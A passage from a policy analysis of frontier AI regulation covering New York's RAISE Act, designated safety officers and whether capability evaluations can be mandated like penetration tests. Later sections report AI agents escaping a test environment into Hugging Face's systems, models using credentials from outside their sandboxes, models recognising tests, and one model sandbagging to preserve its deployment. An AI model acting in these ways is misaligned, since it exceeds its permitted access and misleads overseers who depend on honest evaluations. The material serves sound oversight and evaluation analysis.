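The next table shows how each regime treats the five elements of a programme like the one in Part 500. "Leaves" means the developer must address the subject but chooses the measures.

| Element | California | New York | Illinois | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designated officer | Leaves, as part of internal governance | Leaves; prescribes only contact persons | Leaves; auditors assess how the developer empowers senior staff | Act omits; Code requires clear responsibilities but no single officer |
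| Safety testing | Leaves tests and thresholds; prescribes a published summary of results | Same as California | Same as California | Act prescribes evaluation and adversarial testing; leaves most of the method |
| Access control and audit trails | Leaves security of unreleased weights; omits audit trails | Same as California | Same as California | Act prescribes "adequate" security; leaves the means |
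| Notice to the supervisor | Prescribes: 15 days | Prescribes: 72 hours | Prescribes: 72 hours | Act prescribes notice "without undue delay"; Code sets deadlines |
| Third-party oversight | Leaves use of outside assessors; omits supplier checks | Same as California | Prescribes a yearly audit from 2028; omits supplier checks | Commission may evaluate models; Code provides for outside evaluators, with exceptions |

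Notice is the only element that all four regimes prescribe. The largest omissions in the state laws are records of what users do in the company's systems and checks on its suppliers, both of which Part 500 would lead a bank examiner to look for early.

### How far could DIGIT go by regulation?

New York's supervisor, DIGIT, might be able to fill some of these gaps without a new statute. Section 1429 of the RAISE Act authorises it to adopt regulations "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The section also allows DIGIT to "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would facilitate safety and transparency, such as a duty to send it frameworks or to provide information after a critical safety incident. California's law gives its agency no comparable power to make rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

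The more natural reading of "consider" is that DIGIT can also impose new requirements, because it has a general power to adopt regulations. A developer might still argue that the word only permits DIGIT to think about them.

On that reading, DIGIT has good authority to make rules about information. It could probably require developers to list every capability evaluation they ran on a new model, with the dates, the testers and the results. It could also ask for an annual certificate of compliance like the one banks file, because a certificate is a kind of report, and it could plausibly insist that a senior executive sign it. Section 1428 also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement containing "all the information required by the office", including three contacts for official inquiries. DIGIT could require the statement to name the person who runs the safety programme.

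The Act's text gives less support for a rule requiring every developer to appoint a qualified safety officer with set powers and a duty to report to the board. The Act requires a framework to describe internal governance practices but does not require any particular practice. DIGIT's best argument would be that these practices exist "to ensure implementation" of the framework, and that a company can't ensure implementation if nobody is responsible for it. The developer would reply that a committee could be responsible, and that the legislature left the choice to the company.

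Mandatory tests would be harder still to justify. Section 1421 refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" and to assessments under the developer's own framework, so the company appears free to choose its tests. The Act's history supports this reading, because the legislature repealed the original duty to test for unreasonable risk without an equivalent replacement. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court held that an agency with a general grant of power may not settle broad policy questions that belong to the legislature. Developers would very likely cite that case against a regulation that restored the repealed duty.

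The Act's penalties also suggest a focus on reporting rules. Under section 1427, the Attorney General can seek a fine when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The section does not list failing to appoint an officer or run a test. DIGIT's own fines cover only registration, at $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement, plus any fees owed. So even if a rule on officers or testing survived in court, breaking it might carry no fine unless DIGIT had tied the rule to a required document.

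DFS had a stronger position when it wrote Part 500 because it regulated businesses that needed its permission to operate. A large AI developer must have a current disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. This requirement is a little like a licence, but the Act gives DIGIT no express power to refuse or revoke a statement.

Section 1429 could therefore support much of Part 500's paperwork, possibly including a signed certificate, but probably not its requirements to appoint an officer and conduct tests. No court has ruled on this.

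### The portal and the first guidance

DIGIT has so far relied on forms and guidance. National Law Review's compliance guide, which covers events up to mid-November 2026, describes both but mentions no proposed regulation. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September 2026 and said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Gilman is deputy director for the RAISE Act. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, DFS staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and the state planned to hire more people in the following months. Large developers each pay a proportionate share of the office's costs.

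In November the state opened a registration portal, which large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must use by 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, 2026). A spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against a company that failed to register. Under DFS's guidance, developers must file their summaries of internal-use risk within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. The statute sets a three-month interval but no due date, so this is a small example of DIGIT making an existing duty more precise. On 17 November the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit.

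Hochul also launched a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

### RAISE Act 2.0

At the end of October 2026, before the first Act had taken effect, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much stronger bill, S10731, known as RAISE Act 2.0. Gounardes argued that recent incidents had shown that large companies could not regulate themselves. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes one from July, in which a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

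The bill would cover any company that develops frontier models and has spent more than $1 billion on them over three years, even if it has little revenue because it hasn't released a product yet. Covered companies would have to report every quarter how much of their AI research they have automated. They would also have to report any significant increase in a model's risk, or in its ability to automate research, within 72 hours. State-licensed examiners would assess their safety practices.

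DIGIT could limit the computing resources a developer uses for training and automated research, where necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including a model's deployment in New York. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that fines would be up to $1 million a day for a first violation and up to $3 million a day for later ones. A 30-day repeat violation could therefore cost $90 million. A senior officer would have to certify the company's filings.

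The computing limit is the most radical of these proposals. The current Act lets New York penalise a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but it does not let DIGIT slow the developer down. A limit would also require DIGIT to judge how much computing is too much, which takes far more technical knowledge than checking whether a company has filed a form. The provisions on audits and certification are closer to Part 500. Their inclusion suggests that the bill's sponsors do not want to depend on section 1429 for them.

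### The federal government

Congress has passed no law that sets safety duties for frontier developers, and the Trump administration has tried to restrain the states that have. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't by itself override a state statute, so agencies would have to persuade a court that a federal law or the Constitution does. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California laws prime targets for such a challenge. The administration's later National Policy Framework for AI also calls for federal law to displace state laws, including those that regulate AI development.

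The administration has nevertheless moved towards some oversight. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order directing agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

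Ten days later the government showed that it could stop a model without any AI safety law. Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June because of US export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. For nearly three weeks, export controls affected those models more than any penalty in the state laws could have. But they are a poor substitute for a safety programme because, although they can take a product off the market, they don't specify which tests a developer must run or who must be responsible.

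Several members of Congress want to replace the state laws with a single federal one. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and risk assessment, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would override some state laws on the same subjects. Under that draft, only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request and in response to an imminent threat of catastrophic harm.

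The November midterm elections have made a sweeping override less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress and that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to displace only state laws less strict than itself. Under that version, New York could keep a stricter regime, including any rules that DIGIT adopts. A separate bill, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make government review compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model for 30 days before release, extendable by another 30, and would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment.

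The states have also left room for federal rules. New York's Act lets DIGIT accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the Act's own, provided that developers send DIGIT copies of their reports. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires equivalent independent audits. The voluntary access framework would meet neither test because it gives officials early access to a model but does not require the developer to report anything that goes wrong afterwards.

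## What would a named responsible officer change?

The RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul first signed it in December 2025, required large developers to designate senior compliance personnel in their safety protocols. The amended Act drops that duty, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. Under the New York State Senate's text, each large developer instead provides three points of contact, whose only stated task is "receiving inquiries" from officials, so a developer could name lawyers who have never seen a test result.

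How much New York gave up depends on what the designated people could have done. In other industries, the law uses similar titles for four quite different jobs.

### Four jobs with similar titles

A contact receives the supervisor's questions and finds someone to answer them. An adviser explains what the law requires and checks whether the company complies, but leaves the decisions to others. A programme officer runs the safety programme day to day. An answerable executive heads part of the business and risks a personal fine or ban if that part breaks the rules.

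Data protection officers in the EU advise their organisations and act as a point of contact. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires one at public bodies and at companies whose core business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The company may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. But the officer has little power, because the company makes the decisions and bears the liability. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that an officer has a conflict of interest if another role involves deciding why and how the company processes personal data.

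The security officer in Part 500 is a programme officer, as is the anti-money-laundering officer whom every US bank must designate to coordinate and monitor its daily compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act. American laboratories that hold anthrax, Ebola or other listed pathogens must have a Responsible Official, who needs authority to act for the laboratory, must be physically present there and must ensure that it is inspected every year. The government approves this person only after a security check. This post is probably the closest existing precedent for an officer who guards model weights, since both jobs involve limiting access to a few authorised people for something dangerous that a thief could reproduce.

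Senior managers at British banks have been personally accountable since March 2016, under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Regulators must approve each senior manager in advance, and a written statement sets out the manager's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in the manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

| Post | Closest role | Power to stop a risky activity | What else the law provides |
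|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act point of contact | Contact | None | Name and contact details on file with DIGIT |
| EU data protection officer | Adviser and contact | None | Freedom from instructions, and protection from dismissal for doing the job |
| Part 500 security officer | Programme officer | Not specified | A yearly report to the board, and a signature on the annual statement |
| US anti-money-laundering officer | Programme officer | Depends on the bank | Examiners expect enough authority, independence and resources |
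| Responsible Official for pathogens | Programme officer | Authority to act for the laboratory | Government approval after a security check |
| UK senior manager | Answerable executive | Yes, within the manager's own area | Prior approval by regulators, and personal penalties |

### What AI law asks for

The duty that New York removed set no qualifications, powers or reporting line for the people a developer named, so it guaranteed a programme officer in title only. Its main benefit would have been that the state knew whom to ask.

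The amended Act could still provide some of that. Large developers must renew their disclosure statements every two years, or earlier if the information in them materially changes. As the Act stands, DIGIT learns of a departure only when the person leaving is a contact. If it required the statement to name the head of safety, it would also learn when that person left.

The amendments also removed the original Act's protection for employees and corporate officers who report safety concerns. A designated officer would have been one of the people most likely to need that protection.

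The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice goes further and divides responsibility for systemic risk among several people and bodies. A board committee or other independent body oversees the work, and executives such as the head of research own the risks that their teams create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors risk management and may not also run research or product development. Internal auditors or a similar body check that the process works. Signatories should also give them all enough staff, money, information and computing power.

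This arrangement divides responsibility among several people, since one person can't be an expert in biology, cybersecurity and AI research at once, but it risks leaving nobody able to stop a release. The most useful detail is that the monitoring executive may not also run research, because they would then be judging their own work.

### Posts that developers have created

Anthropic has the closest thing to a designated officer. In September 2023, the first version of its safety policy committed it to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, makes this officer responsible for carrying it out. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, oversees resource allocation and handles reports that staff have broken the policy.

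Anthropic also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the officer together make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that competitors already create, the board and the trust must approve the report too.

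These powers are strong on paper, but the policy doesn't explain what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. Its governance section also doesn't specify who appoints the officer or restrict the officer's dismissal. The policy does protect staff who report violations, and any report about the officer's own conduct must go to at least one board member.

The officer's power also depends on the commitments in the policy. The first version required Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced that commitment with narrower ones that depend partly on what competitors do. An officer who wants to stop a training run now has to rely more on judgement than one in 2024, who could cite the pause requirement.

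The post has produced at least some honest reporting of lapses. In October 2024, after a year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) listed several cases where it had fallen short of the policy's requirements, including a round of evaluations that it finished three days late and tests that left out basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the added risk to be minimal. Outsiders can't tell whether the officer found these lapses or whether the company would have admitted more serious ones.

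OpenAI relies on committees. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and makes all final decisions. That person can also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster" a release. The group has less protection than a European data protection officer. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the group.

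The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI has the formal power to block a release. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all board meetings, according to Fortune (2025).

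The committee has used its power. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a release to be delayed and had met no resistance. The group also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, who do not also sit on the company's board. About a month before the deadline, Kolter was still the only such director.

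Very little of this is clearly enforceable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in May 2026 to comply with the laws of California and the EU, assigns responsibility to two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited, and to the Irish company's board, but names no individual. It refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how OpenAI decides on releases, and lawyers could argue over whether that reference makes the advisory group's role a legal commitment. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and deals with state laws in separate documents, so California's Attorney General can enforce the scaling officer's powers only as far as those documents repeat them.

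Companies can also reorganise these posts quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving, and an executive in charge of both research and safety was to take over the role (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). That executive could not also be the independent monitor that the EU's Code asks for, so OpenAI would have to give that job to someone else.

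In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said its leaders on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that OpenAI had not previously named the executive who oversees this work. A duty to designate an officer would have made clear who was responsible before a journalist had to ask.

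OpenAI still decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of what users had authorised, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The announcement doesn't show whether Jain, the chief executive or the foundation's committee made the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says its safety decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the foundation's committee, so it is unclear how often either body is involved. The advisory group's powers could also change, because OpenAI has been rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* since August, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

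### Do such officers change what companies do?

The British regime has the most encouraging reviews. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. But the firms were answering their own supervisor, and the survey had no comparison group. It is therefore better evidence that firms accept the regime than that they take fewer bad risks.

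One British case resembles a decision to release a model. In 2018 TSB, a retail bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform before the platform was ready, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer during the move, £81,620 for not making sure that a key supplier was prepared. The regulator had to show that a reasonable person in the job would have checked more carefully, but not that Abarca had lied or meant any harm.

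American studies of chief risk officers give harder numbers, although they measure financial risk. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored more than 70 large US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score rose if the chief risk officer was a senior executive and was well paid compared with the chief executive. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less extreme losses during it. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns during the crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive.

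Both results are correlations. A cautious board may give its risk officer more power and also make safer loans, in which case creating the same post elsewhere would not reproduce the board's caution.

Another study found that the post can backfire. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), followed more than 150 large American banks from 1995 to 2010. Banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the newer, riskier derivatives. The study attributes this to other managers becoming less careful once risk was somebody else's job. The same could happen at an AI developer if researchers came to treat safety as the officer's problem.

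TD Bank's case shows that a designated officer achieves little without an adequate budget. The bank had the anti-money-laundering officer that the law requires, so it would have passed any inspection that checked only for one. It also had a rule that budgets should stay flat from year to year, and senior executives applied it to compliance even as the bank and its risks grew. From January 2018 to April 2024, its automated system did not monitor 92% of transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. In October 2024, TD pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

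### Would the officer become a scapegoat?

Security officers often object that a company will name a responsible officer, give that person no power and then let them take the blame. They usually cite two cases.

Joseph Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer in 2016, when hackers stole data on 57 million users and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data, and Sullivan kept the theft from the FTC. In 2022, a jury convicted him of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

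The jury convicted Sullivan of hiding the breach, not of failing to prevent it. The objection still has some force, because prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time, and the judge openly wondered why.

Timothy Brown's case is a better example of the danger. Brown ran security at SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers used to get into US government agencies in 2020. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued Brown and SolarWinds, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024 but allowed those about a security statement on the company's website. The Commission dropped the whole case in November 2025. Brown paid no penalty but spent two years as a defendant.

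Neither case depended on a law that required the company to designate a security officer. Sullivan broke criminal laws that apply to anyone, and the case against Brown rested mainly on securities law. Leaving the designated officer out of an AI statute therefore doesn't protect safety staff from personal liability, and only means they face it without any legal powers. The RAISE Act's own penalties fall on the company.

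How much blame an officer deserves should also depend on how much power they had. Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, a money-transfer company, settled a US government case in 2017 by agreeing to pay $250,000 and accept a three-year ban from similar compliance work. The government alleged that Haider had the authority to cut off agents suspected of defrauding customers and did not use it. Failing to use such authority is a much stronger basis for a penalty than failing to prevent something the officer had no power to stop.

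Liability can distort an officer's judgement. An officer who can be fined for approving a model but not for refusing one will refuse too often. One who expects the government to use internal warnings in court may stop writing them down. It makes more sense to penalise officers for lying, hiding evidence or knowingly ignoring their duties than for approving a model that later causes harm.

### What the post would need

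An AI safety officer needs authority to stop work well before a release. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of its evaluations on 27 June 2026 but advised that the evaluation did not have to stop, according to Not For Private Gain. AI agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. An officer who could veto only public releases could not have halted any of this testing. Authority alone would not have been enough, because the staff who saw the warning signs did not think they justified a halt. The officer also needs prompt information and people who can interpret it.

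The officer needs direct access to the board because the chief executive is most likely to disagree with a delay. The banking evidence on reporting lines supports this only loosely. The officer also needs a budget, as TD Bank's case shows, but the right amount is hard to write into a rule. DFS ran into this problem with its proposal that a bank's security officer be able to direct sufficient resources, which it dropped. A more workable rule would require the officer to state in writing whether the resources are sufficient and the board to reply.

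An officer whom the chief executive can dismiss at will has little power to block a release. European law protects data protection officers from being dismissed for doing their job, but they can't block their employer's decisions. An AI safety officer would need both the power to block a release and protection from dismissal for using it. Pay matters too, since an officer with a large shareholding could lose a lot of money by delaying a model.

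The following clause puts these conditions into a form that a legislature could adopt. It is illustrative and comes from no existing law.

1. A large frontier developer shall designate a senior employee as its safety officer. The officer shall not also run research, product development or sales, and the officer's pay shall not depend on release dates or the share price.
2. The developer shall not release a frontier model, or begin to use one extensively inside the company, without the officer's written approval. The developer shall stop any training run or test when the officer orders it to.
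3. Only the board may overrule the officer, by a recorded majority of the directors who are not employees, after hearing the officer without the chief executive present. Before the work goes ahead, the developer shall send the supervisor the officer's reasons and the board's.
4. Every three months the officer shall tell the board in writing whether the officer has enough staff, computing power and information. The board shall reply in writing within 30 days.
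5. Only the board may dismiss the officer, and never for a decision made in good faith. The developer shall notify the supervisor of any change of officer, with reasons, within five days.
6. The officer shall be personally liable only for knowingly making a false statement, concealing evidence or failing to carry out these duties.

New York's legislature would probably have to pass such a clause itself, because DIGIT's rulemaking power covers reports much more clearly than it covers officer posts.

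### A release the officer opposes

Suppose outside testers take two days to get past a new model's safeguards against biological misuse. The safety officer wants six weeks to fix the problem. The chief executive wants to release the model on Tuesday, because a rival launched a similar one last week.

The amended RAISE Act gives the officer no say over the release, which would be illegal only if it broke the developer's own framework or if the developer misdescribed the risk. At OpenAI, the advisory group could recommend a delay, but the chief executive could reject the advice. It would then be up to the foundation's committee to step in. At Anthropic, the scaling officer could withhold approval, but the policy does not specify what would happen next.

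Under the model clause, the developer can't release the AI model on Tuesday unless the officer signs or the board votes for release. The chief executive can bring new evidence or offer a smaller release, perhaps to vetted customers only. If neither persuades the officer, the dispute goes to the board. If the outside directors vote four to three for release, the developer must send DIGIT both sets of reasons before it goes ahead. DIGIT has no power under the current Act to stop the release, but the four directors have put their names to overruling a written warning, so they can't claim they weren't warned if someone later uses the model in an attack.

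An inspector could check almost every step of this from signatures, minutes and dates. But the inspector would need technical experts to determine whether the officer was right about the safeguards, and the clause doesn't require anyone to ask that question.

The chief executive could also avoid the confrontation. The company might call the new model a minor update that needs no approval, so the law would need to define a new model clearly. Managers could delay the testers' report until after the officer has signed. The simplest way round the clause is to recommend an agreeable person for the job. Government vetting, like that for the Responsible Official at a pathogen laboratory, would screen out people with a dangerous background but would not reveal who is likely to give in to the chief executive.

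## Can safety testing be prescribed as penetration testing is?

A safety officer who must approve a release needs test results, and so does a supervisor checking the officer's decision. The yearly penetration test in section 500.5 of Part 500 is one possible template. A capability evaluation looks similar because it also involves skilled people trying to make a system do something harmful before an enemy does. The two differ most in how easy their results are to interpret.

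### Why the rule works for banks

In the 2017 text of Part 500, reproduced by Arnold & Porter, the target of a penetration test is an "Information System". A bank can list its servers, applications and network connections, so it can agree with the tester in advance what the test will cover. Penetration testing is also an established trade, so calling a tester "qualified" has some meaning. A yearly test makes sense because most of a bank's systems stay in place from one year to the next.

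When testers find a way into a bank's database, they write down the steps, and the bank's engineers can follow them to reach the same database. The repair is usually a familiar one, such as installing a patch or closing an account, and the testers can then try again.

Section 500.5 can require penetration testing without setting a pass mark because, if a tester reaches customer records from the internet, nobody needs to debate whether that is a problem. A clean result is much less informative, because a lazy tester also finds nothing. But the rule is useful whenever a test finds a flaw.

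### From a threat to a score

A capability evaluation starts with choosing which harm to test for, but a general-purpose model has no list of functions to choose from, so the developer has to set the test's boundary. Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues argue that judging whether a model increases biological risk requires a sound theory of how it could do so and a robust way to test that theory. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one. Another developer could reasonably set different thresholds, and Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its changes.

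Next, testers must draw out everything the model can do, a step researchers call elicitation. Released models refuse many dangerous requests, so Anthropic ran some of its tests on a "helpful-only" version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards. According to the system card, the report that accompanies a model's release, even this version occasionally refused or underperformed.

Results also depend on how much computing and time the model gets, so a low score can reflect too little of either. In one test, models analyse a small set of measurements and design new RNA sequences. The standard version allows two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Another version allows 24 hours and two million tokens, and includes eight graded reports from earlier attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in the second version. An outside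 assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, estimates that human participants in the standard version had two to ten times the model's resources, measured in money.

A capability evaluation most resembles a penetration test in its scoring, because anyone with the same questions and settings can rerun an automated test and expect a similar score. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221.

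But these tests become less informative as models improve. Anthropic didn't run its automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. It also plans to retire a test of whether models can get dangerous DNA orders past screening, since it doubts that a high score means the designs would work. If a legislature had written these tests into a fixed schedule, developers would still have to run them, and the supervisor would learn little from the results.

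Anthropic therefore relies more on experts, whose ratings are harder to reproduce. Two chemistry experts rated the help from Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero. In a penetration test, the third tester could have followed the first two testers' notes to check whether their attack worked.

Cybersecurity is easier to test because many tests have a known answer. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that the threshold for dangerous ability was better defined in cybersecurity than it is in biology, where the ability is harder to observe and measure.

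### Models that recognise a test

A frontier model may behave differently if it detects a test, whereas a bank's server responds to a penetration tester exactly as it would to a real attacker. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, reading the internal activity of each of six models, could separate test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. This shows that the models represent the difference internally, but not that it affects their behaviour.

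Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a poor way to measure how often it recognises a test. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). An inspector who searched the transcripts for such remarks would have wrongly concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

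Anthropic now looks for this awareness inside the model. It found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting that influence a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic does little to estimate how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

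That gap makes good results hard to interpret. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and the models could complete most of the tasks only by escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. Its outputs also mentioned the possibility of a test more often than those of earlier Claude models, so it might have behaved better because it suspected one. However, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness scores, but their escape rates were 3.3% and 21%. Awareness alone therefore probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

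The worst case for a capability evaluation is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly, because a low score makes release more likely. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes tests of Meta's Muse Spark by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates models. In its written reasoning, Muse Spark mentioned Apollo by name and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", and it sandbagged to preserve its deployment.

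Nobody knows how to reliably build a model that never notices a test, so no rule can make developers do it, but a rule could require them to measure how noticing a test changes a model's behaviour. Researchers have added and removed thoughts about testing in models' written reasoning and seen the rate of covert actions change. Developers could run similar experiments on each new model and report the difference in that rate.

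### High scores and real harm

Even an honest score on a good test may reveal little about real-world danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to work through five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

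Only 4 of the 77 participants with AI models completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them. The models often gave wrong answers when participants needed specific genetic sequences or materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Leading models were already outperforming experts on biology benchmarks, so a rule restricting any model with an expert-level score would have applied to models that made no clear difference to whether novices completed the tasks.

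The trial doesn't prove that such models are harmless. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a small hindrance to more than a doubling. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and today's are much more capable.

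A legislature could require a trial like this instead of a benchmark, but requiring one before every release would delay each model by months. In this trial, the laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the results appeared the following February. It would be more practical to run one every year or two to check whether the cheaper tests still predict its results.

### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

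In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes much of the evidence. Teams had 16 hours to solve a scientific problem with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. Thirteen of 16 participants on a task about viruses that infect bacteria, and 14 of 16 on a task about rare earths, said they could not have finished in time without the model.

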